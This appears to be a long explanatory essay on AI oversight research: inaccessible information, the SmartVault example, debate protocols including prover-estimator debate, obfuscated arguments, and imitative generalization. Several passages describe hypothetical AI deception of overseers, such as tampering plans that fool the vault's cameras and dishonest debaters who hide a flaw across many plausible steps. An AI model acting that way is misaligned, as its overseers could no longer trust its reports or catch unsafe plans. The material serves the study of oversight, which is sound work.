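Overseers who distrust the model can still use it by asking only questions whose answers they can check, treating everything else as a suggestion, and accepting that the work will go more slowly.

Testing a model's answer without checking how the model reached it works well when answers are hard to find but easy to test. If a model proposes a new glue, a chemist can make some and measure how strongly it holds. This gives reliable information about the glue's strength, but it might not reveal a slow release of toxic fumes, so the chemist must check the glue's safety some other way.

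People could decide to carry out only the plans they understand. Suppose they understand 1,000 of the ten million plans for the SmartVault, and none of the ten tampering plans is among them. The rule then excludes the tampering plans, but it also excludes almost every honest plan, including perhaps the only ones that would stop a skilled thief. It also doesn't protect people from a plan that they wrongly believe they understand. Each setting in the cluster example might look reasonable, and the email would certainly look harmless.

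Overseers could also search less hard, by choosing at random from the best 1% of the plans. All ten tampering plans would be among these 100,000, so the chance of choosing one would fall from certainty to one in 10,000. But the chosen plan will usually be worse than the best honest one. The method also becomes less useful as the goal gets harder, because if only fifty honest plans would work, a random choice from the best 100,000 will almost always fail.

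Researchers disagree about how much such limits could help. In a discussion in late 2021, Richard Ngo suggested building systems that state plans without executing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that this would not be a significant improvement if people then carried out plans powerful enough to change the world. A plan that people do not understand is dangerous even if people execute it, and a plan too weak to have large effects does not solve the original problem. Rohin Shah thought such limits would at least raise the level of intelligence at which disaster became possible, and that this might be enough. People carrying out a plan could notice that it was leading to an outcome they did not want, unless it was too complicated for them to tell.

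I find Shah's position more persuasive for the near future and Yudkowsky's for the worst case. Many useful plans today are simple enough for a careful person to follow, but Christiano's argument concerns a time when the valuable ones are too complex for that.

### Whether the extra cost matters

Using the model only in limited ways gives up some of what it can do. Amplification and debate would let overseers use more of it, but Christiano and colleagues reject both methods in their 2021 report because of a drawback.

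One reader of the report was surprised that this was its only detailed objection to them. The reader argues that the owner of the SmartVault wants to keep a diamond, and loses nothing if a neighbour finds a cheaper way to protect another diamond, or finds one sooner. A cheap vault is not really competitive if it loses the diamond. The reader imagines the owner admitting to friends that the diamond is gone, and that the vault's mechanical arm was holding a photograph of the room in front of the camera. The friends had warned against the SmartVault and had paid five times as much for a vault based on debate.

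For example, if the cheap vault cost $1 million, the debate-based one cost $5 million and the diamond were worth $50 million, the extra $4 million would be worth paying whenever it reduced the chance of losing the diamond by more than 8 percentage points. The reader also suggests spending enough on checking to keep up with the AI, or debating the plans themselves instead of adding a checker to a plan that an opaque system has already chosen.

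This is a good objection to the example, and it applies to many real uses of AI. A hospital or a power station can often afford several times more for a system it can check. But the reader grants that cost could be crucial if developers believe they are racing to build the first transformative AI, which seems to be the situation Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mathematically analyses a race between AI developers. Each developer must trade off safety against doing well in the race, though a disaster would harm everyone. In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain that developers are tempted to cut corners because the winner gains such a large advantage.

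A simpler example shows why the temptation to skip checks is hard to resist. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. If both check their systems properly, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If only one skips the checks, that developer wins 90% of the time but creates a 20% risk of disaster. If both skip them, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 30%. The table gives the average result for one developer.

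| | Rival checks | Rival skips checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer checks** | 50 | −10 |
| **Developer skips checks** | 70 | 20 |

Each developer gains by skipping the checks whatever its rival does, so both skip them and each ends up with 20 instead of 50. A developer who skips the checks bears only part of the harm and may win the whole prize, whereas the owner of the diamond bears the whole loss if the cheap vault fails.

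These numbers assume that checking slows a developer down a lot. If it lowered the chance of winning only from 50% to 49% against a rival who skipped it, the rival would get 31 (51 minus 20) by skipping and 50 by checking, so neither developer would have a reason to skip. Better information can also help. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that developers who know each other's capabilities won't start a dangerous race in the mistaken belief that they are behind.

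It is also unclear whether amplification and debate would work with unlimited resources. When asked, Christiano guessed that they probably would not, at least without a lot more work. Even a very large group of people and assistants with unlimited time might never work out all the science that a model had learned. He acknowledged that his counterexamples became stranger and less clear once he could no longer appeal to limited resources.

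### Whether safety must cost something

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Christiano's 2020 essay and was more pessimistic than he was. Debate relies on information about what would convince a human judge, and amplification relies on information about what people would conclude if they thought long enough about a question. Both are indirect ways of finding out how to achieve human goals. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can reason directly about paperclips with everything it knows, so it has an advantage even if nobody exploits the indirect method. Kosoy thought any technique for extracting the hidden information would probably either add another disadvantage of this kind or create another way to attack the system.

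Wei Dai, another critic, gave a more practical reason to expect an AI that serves complicated human values to be at a disadvantage. It has more parts than an AI with a simple goal, which makes it harder to design, maintain and secure.

Both arguments make some extra cost likely, but neither shows how large it would be. Christiano asked another person who expected a strong tradeoff whether safety would require 1,000% more work, or 10%, or 0.1%. He saw the theoretical question as how the extra cost grows with the cost of the system. Let $C$ be the cost of an unsafe system and $h(C)$ the extra cost of making it safe. If $h(C) = C/10$, safety adds 10% at every scale. If $h(C)$ grows only as fast as $\sqrt{C}$, a system that costs 100 times as much needs only 10 times as much extra spending, so an overhead of 10% falls to 1%. Christiano guessed that the extra cost would grow more slowly than $C$,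 though he thought translation between languages without a bilingual speaker might be an exception.

Kosoy herself hoped for a period in which people had deployed safe superhuman AI systems and nobody had deployed unsafe ones of comparable importance, so that the safe systems could help set up a defence. This hope did not depend on safety having no drawbacks.

Christiano attributed an even more pessimistic view to MIRI. He summed up its approach to inaccessible information as "despair", together with a hope of finding some other way to build powerful AI. MIRI's own writing largely supports the part about seeking another way. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that systems built on principles like those of current machine learning would be too opaque to align in practice, so MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. But MIRI was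 fairly hopeful, and some of its researchers thought the work might eventually lead to ways of attacking all the basic problems of alignment. They were not trying to match machine learning in speed or computational efficiency, so even if they had succeeded, their safe method might have lost to a more efficient one.

Christiano's word "despair" became a better description six months later, when MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed" and that the organisation's research leaders were quite pessimistic about most of the alternatives they had seen. Soares did not know whether the problem was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject, and some staff still hoped to rescue the work. Christiano, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that he saw a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure.

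MIRI has since turned to politics. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says the organisation has been arguing for a global halt since 2024. A halt that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of refusing to use an opaque model, but people would still have to do without whatever they could have learned from it.

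## The case that debate can check the model's claims anyway

Christiano's argument depends on good models being hard to find. Supporters of debate answer that the judge does not have to repeat the search. The two debaters are copies of the trained model, so both already have whatever the search found, and the judge only has to settle their last point of disagreement. Irving has been developing this answer since 2018, more recently with other computer scientists, including Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind.

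*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function will return the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company's servers run a different version. The judge can look up the version, and that may decide the debate even though the judge has not read the program and does not know how either debater learned to write code.

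The same approach might work for claims whose full proof would be too long for anyone to read, because the judge reads only the disputed part.

### What two debaters can prove to a judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can do only quick calculations will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if two debaters with unlimited computing power argue as well as possible. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

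The proof uses the halving method that settles disputes about long simulations. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, so it can run for about 10<sup>30</sup> steps without repeating itself. In each round, the debaters halve the disputed part of the run by stating what the memory contains at its midpoint, so 100 rounds are enough to narrow a dispute about the whole run to a single step.

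This works only if the judge can read what the memory contains. If it is too large to read, a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and decide later what the description meant. A predictor's internal picture of a whole building would certainly be too large. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), propose cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the vague statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. The opponent can then show the judge any conflict between the copy's answers and what the debater says later. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

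A newer result concerns how much the judge has to read. Any calculation on a computer can run on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge needs to inspect at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate's stated output must fail to follow from its stated inputs, and the second debater gives the number of such a gate. The judge reads that number and then three more bits, which are the gate's output and its two inputs. For a trillion gates the number takes 40 bits, so the judge reads 43 in all. A circuit a million times larger would require only 63.

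The first debater does most of the work, because it has to write out a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. The general theory in this paper assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, but this procedure requires only enough to run the circuit.

A neural network can run on such a circuit, so a judge could confirm what the SmartVault's predictor outputs by reading a few dozen bits. As with the halving method, this would not show whether the output is true. The theorem concerns a fixed function that the judge and both debaters know, and the judge could confirm the output of a network with random weights just as easily.

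### Adding human judgment

The theory needs a source of true answers to bring in facts about the world. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a human-judgment oracle, an imaginary device that takes a question and returns, in one step, the yes or no that a person would give. The debaters may predict the oracle's answers as often as they like, but only the questions that the judge puts to a person count as human effort.

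They built a method called doubly-efficient debate around this oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains it with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan: find the studies, leave out those with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a question for human judgment. The debate then has three steps:

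1. The first debater carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the plan requires a judgment.
2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If there are 2,000 studies and each requires five human judgments, checking everything would take 10,000 judgments, while the debate takes one. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the plan, even if its opponent uses far more. The full version allows for human answers that vary from one occasion to the next. It requires more judgments, but the number still does not grow with the length of the plan.

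The method requires the first debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that this could be hopeless for a model that has learned from data. The complete argument might be as long as the training set, while the model answers in a moment using shortcuts it learned in training. This is very close to the case Christiano had in mind.

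One improvement is to argue first in the model's own larger steps and expand only the disputed one. If an answer takes 1,000 of these steps and each stands for 1,000 smaller ones that a person could judge, the full argument has a million steps, but the debaters need to write out only 2,000. This assumes that someone can break each larger step into steps a person could judge with reasonable effort, which Christiano doubts, and that the second debater can tell which step is wrong.

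### Obfuscated arguments

The second debater often can't tell which step of an argument is flawed. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through steps that all look sound, and neither debater can locate the flaw. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one still doesn't know which step to attack.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It only has to rule out factors up to the square root, so it splits that range in two and says that neither half contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies, and that is extremely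 hard to find out. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen half in two again. After ten guesses, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is 1 in 1,024, and that range is still far too large to search.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate by itself, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They are more worried about a recipe that works for many false claims. To defend a false claim $F$, choose a statement $A$ that both debaters consider about equally likely to be true or false. Then assert two things:

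- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

The second assertion is false if $A$ is true, and the first is false if $A$ is false. Exactly one is therefore false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each assertion in a similar way. Each round doubles the number of assertions, so twenty rounds produce about a million, only one of which is false. For the SmartVault, $F$ might be the claim that the diamond will still be there at midnight, and $A$ a claim about the position of a relay that neither debater can predict.

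An honest argument can look the same to the judge. It may be long, every part of it may matter, and the opponent may insist that it contains a mistake without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano, who had seen people use such tactics in debates about physics problems, concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make it fail. Debate limited to such arguments can settle far less than PSPACE. When the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish roughly what that debater could have written out in full.

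An early proposed remedy was to let the opponent set test questions. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the dishonest debater where the product's factors lie. If the copy cannot answer, the debater probably does not know where the original number's factors lie either. But this test requires the opponent to make up a similar problem whose answer it knows, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes problems for which that is too hard.

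### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras then changed what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate it no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, supplies the probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which on average is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
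2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and Alice loses.
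5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level a person judges the claim, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Suppose Bob says there is a 30% chance that a plan for the SmartVault is safe, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for her subclaims imply an 80% chance, she gains in proportion to the 50-point difference. If she had said 30% was too high, she would have lost as much. Bob therefore has to keep his probabilities consistent from one level to the next, and his final probability has to agree with the person's verdict.

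Now suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, one of which is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. This implies her conclusion is false, as he said at the start. Alice has to pick a subclaim to continue with, and she knows no better than Bob which one is false. She will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it will be only 25 points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there will be about 6 points. She gains very little from an argument that would have won under the older rules.

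Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about these rules. Let $d$ be the number of levels below the original question, and let $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho) measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors. The first result, completeness, says that an honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose argument has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, can on almost every question expect to earn

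$$\text{at least } \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. The second result, soundness, says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings

$$\text{at or below } \frac{\Pr(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

The error term $\eta$ can be made as small as Bob likes by using more computation. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right half the time can earn about 0.002 plus $\eta$, so training that rewards earnings should favour honesty.

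Soundness is the more surprising result, because it holds even if Alice's subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer. Bob needs more computation as Alice uses more, but he never has to solve a problem that is beyond them both. His computation is also proportional to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

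The proof also does not give a practical way to build Bob. It starts with uninformative estimates and adjusts them until Alice cannot tell them from the truth, but each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training would still have to find him.

The guarantee also applies only on average. If the questions are about randomly chosen plans, Alice could be wrong about all ten tampering plans among the ten million for the SmartVault, and her average accuracy would hardly change. But a search would choose one of those ten.

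### Arguments that survive small errors

The number $\rho$ decides how useful these results are. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and the errors may be connected in any way at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

For example, suppose a claim depends on what 99 published studies found.

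| How the conclusion depends on the studies | Errors needed to change it | Approximate $\rho$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| A majority must support it, and 66 do | 17 | 4 |
| A majority must support it, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 must support it, and all do | 1 | 99 |

In the first row, someone would have to falsify about a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the conclusion, and anyone who checked a few at random would soon notice. In the last row, one false study is enough, and it is easy to hide.

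Honest provers need stability because a dishonest Bob can imitate an honest one. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with four subclaims that are all true and all matter. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 25% chance of being the false one. He would give the same figures for an obfuscated argument, so the judge can't use them to tell the two cases apart, and the rules reject fragile arguments whether they are right or wrong. This protects the judge against false claims but can also keep the judge from accepting some true ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current coauthors found and corrected the mistake.

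*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice breaks up the claim and answers each subclaim herself. If Bob can show that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim. Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. In the first row of the table, he would pick one of the 66 supporting studies at random.

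If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate catches her with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and running the debate 300 times would catch her about 99% of the time. This would take 300 human judgments, whereas a full check of three levels with 99 subclaims per claim would take 970,299. The guarantee holds for every individual question, so overseers could apply it to the one plan that a search has chosen, where a guarantee that only holds on average over many plans is least reassuring.

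Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if debaters and judges can put questions to people but know nothing else about how people decide. The number of questions must then grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$, which is no better than checking everything when every part of the argument matters. The developers of prover-estimator debate suggest leaving such arguments to software that checks mathematical proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible for mathematics, but less so for a vault, where a plan may be safe only if every one of a hundred components works as intended.

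### Knowledge that comes from data

Barnes was impressed by the theorems about prover-estimator debate but did not think they should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. Barnes argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument, but the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look just as suspicious, and the new rules do not achieve this. Even a method that could tell honest arguments from dishonest ones might miss a lot, Barnes added, because a model may know things that it cannot support with an argument people could understand. One of the protocol's developers agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

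Debate researchers had already accepted a limit of this kind. While choosing physics questions, Barnes and colleagues had trouble with one about a slinky, a loose coiled spring, because videos clearly showed how it behaves but nobody could explain why. The researchers did not expect debate to work when a debater can only say that it has seen something happen. A learned world model may be in that position for much of what it predicts.

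*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a theoretical reason to think an understandable argument exists. Human judgment and the AI's processing are both kinds of computation. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, any computer can imitate any other with only a moderate slowdown, so people should be able to carry out the AI's computation in steps they can judge. The remaining problem is length. If people need the square of the number of steps the AI needs, a computation that takes the AI a million steps would take people a trillion.

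This answer works for computations but is much weaker for facts. An argument that the diamond will be there needs premises about diamonds, cameras and locks, and the Church–Turing thesis does not supply these.

Learned knowledge rests on many weak pieces of evidence, but an argument of that kind can be very stable. In the Klingon example, about half of the 700 passages would have to point the other way to bring the odds back to even, so $\rho$ is only about 2. Debate fails there because no person can judge what even one passage shows, not because there are so many passages.

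In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems' advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the universe that people have not than from doing computations that people cannot. They think research on debate has concentrated on the wrong advantage, because it usually assumes the computational one. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

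They therefore study debaters who do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. The debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. In one example, a proposer may by chance start with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and its opponent may give a reply that fails to defeat it. The proposer has not lost, so it repeats the same answer and argument indefinitely. On average at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, although the proposer loses no more than 1.5 debates. The problem goes away if training penalises the opponent for losing debates that it could have won. In another example, competing debaters can be wrong half the time even with this penalty, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake.

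Errors by the judge make learning even harder. Suppose the debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge (here $d$ is no longer the number of levels), and the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $k \times d$. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels eventually add only about $k$ mistakes. With $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, the number of mistakes is proportional to 200 in the worst case for debate, but closer to 20, plus smaller terms, in standard online learning.

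These results concern how debaters learn what will convince a judge. They do not show that a judge can recover what a model has learned from video. The theory defines the correct answer as the one a debater can defend against every possible reply, so a true claim about the vault does not count as correct if nobody could defend it to the judge.

### A debate about the diamond

In the SmartVault, debate works best when the trick relies on something people understand. Suppose the search proposes a plan of thousands of commands. One debater says the real diamond will be on the pedestal at midnight, and the other says a mechanical arm will swap it for a replica at 11:40. They narrow the dispute to whether a particular command switches on the arm's motor, and the judge checks the wiring diagram, which nobody needs to understand the predictor to do. The overseer would probably never have noticed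 that command, but the opponent had a strong reason to point it out. A tampering plan can get past this debate only if the opponent does not know about the trick or cannot demonstrate it.

The judge's answers at the bottom of the tree also have to be right. If the last question is whether the stone in a picture is a diamond, and the stone is a perfect fake, a person will say yes. The theorems assume the human-judgment oracle's answer is true, so this wrong answer would count as a correct result. The opponent has to steer the debate towards a question that people can judge more reliably, such as what the arm did.

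Sometimes there is no such question. Suppose the opponent predicts that an unusual sequence of vibrations will loosen the case, and no diagram covers this. Asked why, it can cite a few similar sequences, but its only further reason is that the model's training favours this prediction. Even a vault expert cannot tell whether that is a good reason. The judge can reject every plan that depends on such claims, which is safe but gives up many of the plans that made the model worth using.

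The debaters could try to make the claim more precise. One might say that a certain rule about vibrations predicts the recorded videos better than a rival rule does. Checking this is a calculation, which debate handles very well. Even if the calculation took 10<sup>24</sup> gates, a judge who trusted the recordings would have to read only 83 bits. But the debaters would have to be able to state both rules, and then run them on all the recordings to settle one small point in one debate. If the rules disagreed only about things the cameras never show, they would fit the recordings equally well. The judge would then have to decide which rule was more plausible, and could do that only by understanding them.

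## The case for searching only among models people can understand

Debate leaves the choice between equally accurate rules until after training, when the model may already rely on a rule that nobody can state. Christiano (*Learning the prior*, 2020) proposed making this choice part of the search. Engineers would look for a description of the world that people find plausible and can use to predict the data themselves, rather than accept any weights that predict well. Barnes (*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, 2021) called the method imitative generalization because the final system extends its knowledge to new questions the way a person would.

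Christiano published the idea a month after his essay on inaccessible information and thought it could resolve the problem he had described there. Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Barnes later told AXRP that the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work, although some completely impractical versions would do roughly the right thing.

### How the method works

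Let $D$ be a large set of past questions with known answers, such as several years of forecasts, and let $D^*$ be a set of new questions that matter for planning. If $D$ were small, someone could read it all and then answer the new questions. If there were too many new questions, that person could answer a random sample and a model could learn to imitate the answers. Imitative generalization is for cases where $D$ is far too large for anyone to read. People rely instead on a description $z$, which at its simplest is a few pages of background material. The best description is

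$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\left[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

The first term, the human prior, measures how probable a person finds the description before seeing the data. The second adds up the human likelihoods, each of which measures how probable the person would consider the known answer $y$ to question $x$ if everything in $z$ were true.

The method gets around Christiano's objection to amplification by having a computer search for the description, so nobody has to divide the search among assistants. Only the scoring of the data has to be divided, which is easy because a person can judge each likelihood by looking at a single example. Once the computer has found a good description, debaters can use it for every later question without going back to the data.

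People could not score billions of descriptions on billions of examples, so models imitate their judgments:

1. People judge how plausible various descriptions are, and a model learns to imitate them.
2. People judge how plausible an answer is if a given description is true, and a second model learns to imitate them.
3. A computer searches for the highest-scoring description, using the two models in place of people. When the search reaches unfamiliar kinds of description, people supply new judgments and engineers update the models.
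4. People use the winning description to answer a random sample of the new questions. Another model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest.

Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for exact probabilities, so they would compare pairs of descriptions or answers instead.

The imitating models only have to predict what a person would say. As Christiano explained to a reader, storing facts about the data doesn't help them do this, so any fact that improves the predictions has to go into $z$, where people can use it. In imitative generalization, a description gets a high score only if people can predict the data with it. If a model were instead trained to give predictions along with explanations, and rewarded for explanations that sound sensible, nothing would force the explanations to match the reasons for the predictions.

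The last model answers questions from the same pool as the ones it learned from, which is where neural networks are most reliable. This still guarantees good answers only on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a model that learns from $N$ answers and then gives $10N$ more, where each answer has a 1 in $10N$ chance of being catastrophic. If $N$ is 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 10% during training and 63% during use. Christiano agreed that overseers would need another way to handle such rare failures. His aim was to give them the knowledge to tell good behaviour from bad.

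For the SmartVault, $z$ might describe the actuators, the sensors and the ways a plan can affect both. An overseer could then check whether a command would swap the diamond for a replica by looking up what the command does, without relying on the predicted video.

### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with people who are familiar with dogs but do not know the names of the breeds. They have labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and they must label new photos in which some of the huskies are on grass. Two rules fit the old photos. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The second is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half contains a lot of white pixels.

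Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photos and each rule gives every correct label a probability of 95%. People give the dog rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, since a husky could look many other ways, and the snow rule 1 in a million.

| | Dog rule | Snow rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log prior | −6.9 | −13.8 |
| Log likelihood of the 1,000 photos | −51.3 | −51.3 |
| **Total score** | **−58.2** | **−65.1** |
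| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 95% | 2% |

Both rules fit the photos equally well, so the prior determines which is more probable. The dog rule's natural log probability is 6.9 higher, which makes it 1,000 times as probable, and people who use it will label the new photo correctly. A neural network trained on the same photos might just as easily learn the snow rule, because it has no particular bias against a rule about white pixels.

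The prior counts only once, while every photo counts separately. If the snow rule gave the correct labels a probability of 96% instead of 95%, it would gain about 10.5 over the 1,000 photos, enough to outweigh the prior. This could easily happen, because snow is real evidence in these photos. The best remedy is a richer description, such as "huskies are wolf-like dogs that people usually photograph on snow". It would fit the photos as well as the snow rule does and still recognise a husky on grass, but the search has to find it.

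Barnes notes that the example is artificial, because people could consult a guide to dog breeds. The method is meant for subjects on which nobody could write such a guide.

### Text or an annotated network

A description that could compete with a large neural network would be much longer than a few pages. Christiano imagined a library of facts and rules of thumb, too large for anyone to read in full, which people would use with the help of amplification or debate. In a debate, two debaters would quote short passages and argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true. The judge would need to understand almost nothing else in it. The library need not exist in full, since another model could produce any passage on request. Christiano preferred to organise it as a tree, in which each complex idea leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result directly.

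About a year later he was less hopeful about very large descriptions, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He now expected $z$ to be about the same size as the weights of an ordinary neural network, since the weights already summarise the data and $z$ only has to do as well as they do. But he added that such a description would probably have to look a lot like the weights, which seemed really hard to achieve and might just restate the original problem.

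One of the two forms of $z$ that Barnes compares is text, which is easy to read in small pieces but hard to search through because gradient descent cannot adjust words as smoothly as weights. People could help by proposing descriptions, which a model would learn to imitate and extend. A more serious difficulty is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Written instructions for recognising a dog from raw pixels would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

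The other form is a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 might detect dog ears. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label photos. With text alone, they would have to work through each photo pixel by pixel, but with an annotated network they could read off which detectors had responded to floppy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat. The low-level vision could remain opaque. Engineers could also start from a network trained in the ordinary way and improve its weights and notes together.

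The notes have to be true, and good predictions do not guarantee that. Someone could label the snow detector "husky" and the network would perform just as well on the training photos. People therefore also use the human prior to judge whether the notes fit the wiring. If the supposed husky detector responds to snow and receives nothing from the detectors for ears, tail and coat, they can reject the label.

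This check is harder than the example suggests, because a single neuron rarely has one meaning. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) explains that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, and its contribution depends on context. "Neuron 327 detects dog ears" might be true for photos of dogs but false for photos of furniture. The notes would have to describe patterns across many neurons, and there could be far more patterns than neurons.

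An annotated network is close to Microscope AI, an idea associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Engineers train a predictive model, examine what it has learned, and use that knowledge, rather than the model itself, to help people make decisions. This avoids deploying anything that acts like an agent, and people can inspect each concept before they rely on it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a check that the model is not searching for ways to achieve some goal. It also suggests that such systems may be too narrow to compete with more general AI.

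OpenAI's Microscope is a small example of what this could look like. It is a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, and Barnes reports that the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

Microscope AI extracts a readable description from a trained network, whereas imitative generalization searches among readable descriptions from the start. The difference shrinks if the best $z$ is an ordinary network plus notes. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalization might become a version of Microscope AI. In that case, its success would depend on whether people can explain existing networks with reasonable effort.

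### World models written as programs

A description can also be a program, which people can read and a computer can run. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a system that learns such programs for ten simple video games. Players see a grid of coloured squares and have to discover the rules, for example that yellow squares are deadly or that destroying every green square wins the game. The system writes its theory of the game as a short list of rules, and scores each theory by

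$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\;P(L \mid T)\;P(T)$$

Here $T$ is the theory, $E$ is what the system has seen while playing, and $L$ is written advice from an earlier player. Apart from the advice, this has the same form as the score in imitative generalization, but the researchers fixed the prior themselves. It favours theories with fewer rules and gives any two kinds of object a 25% chance of affecting each other.

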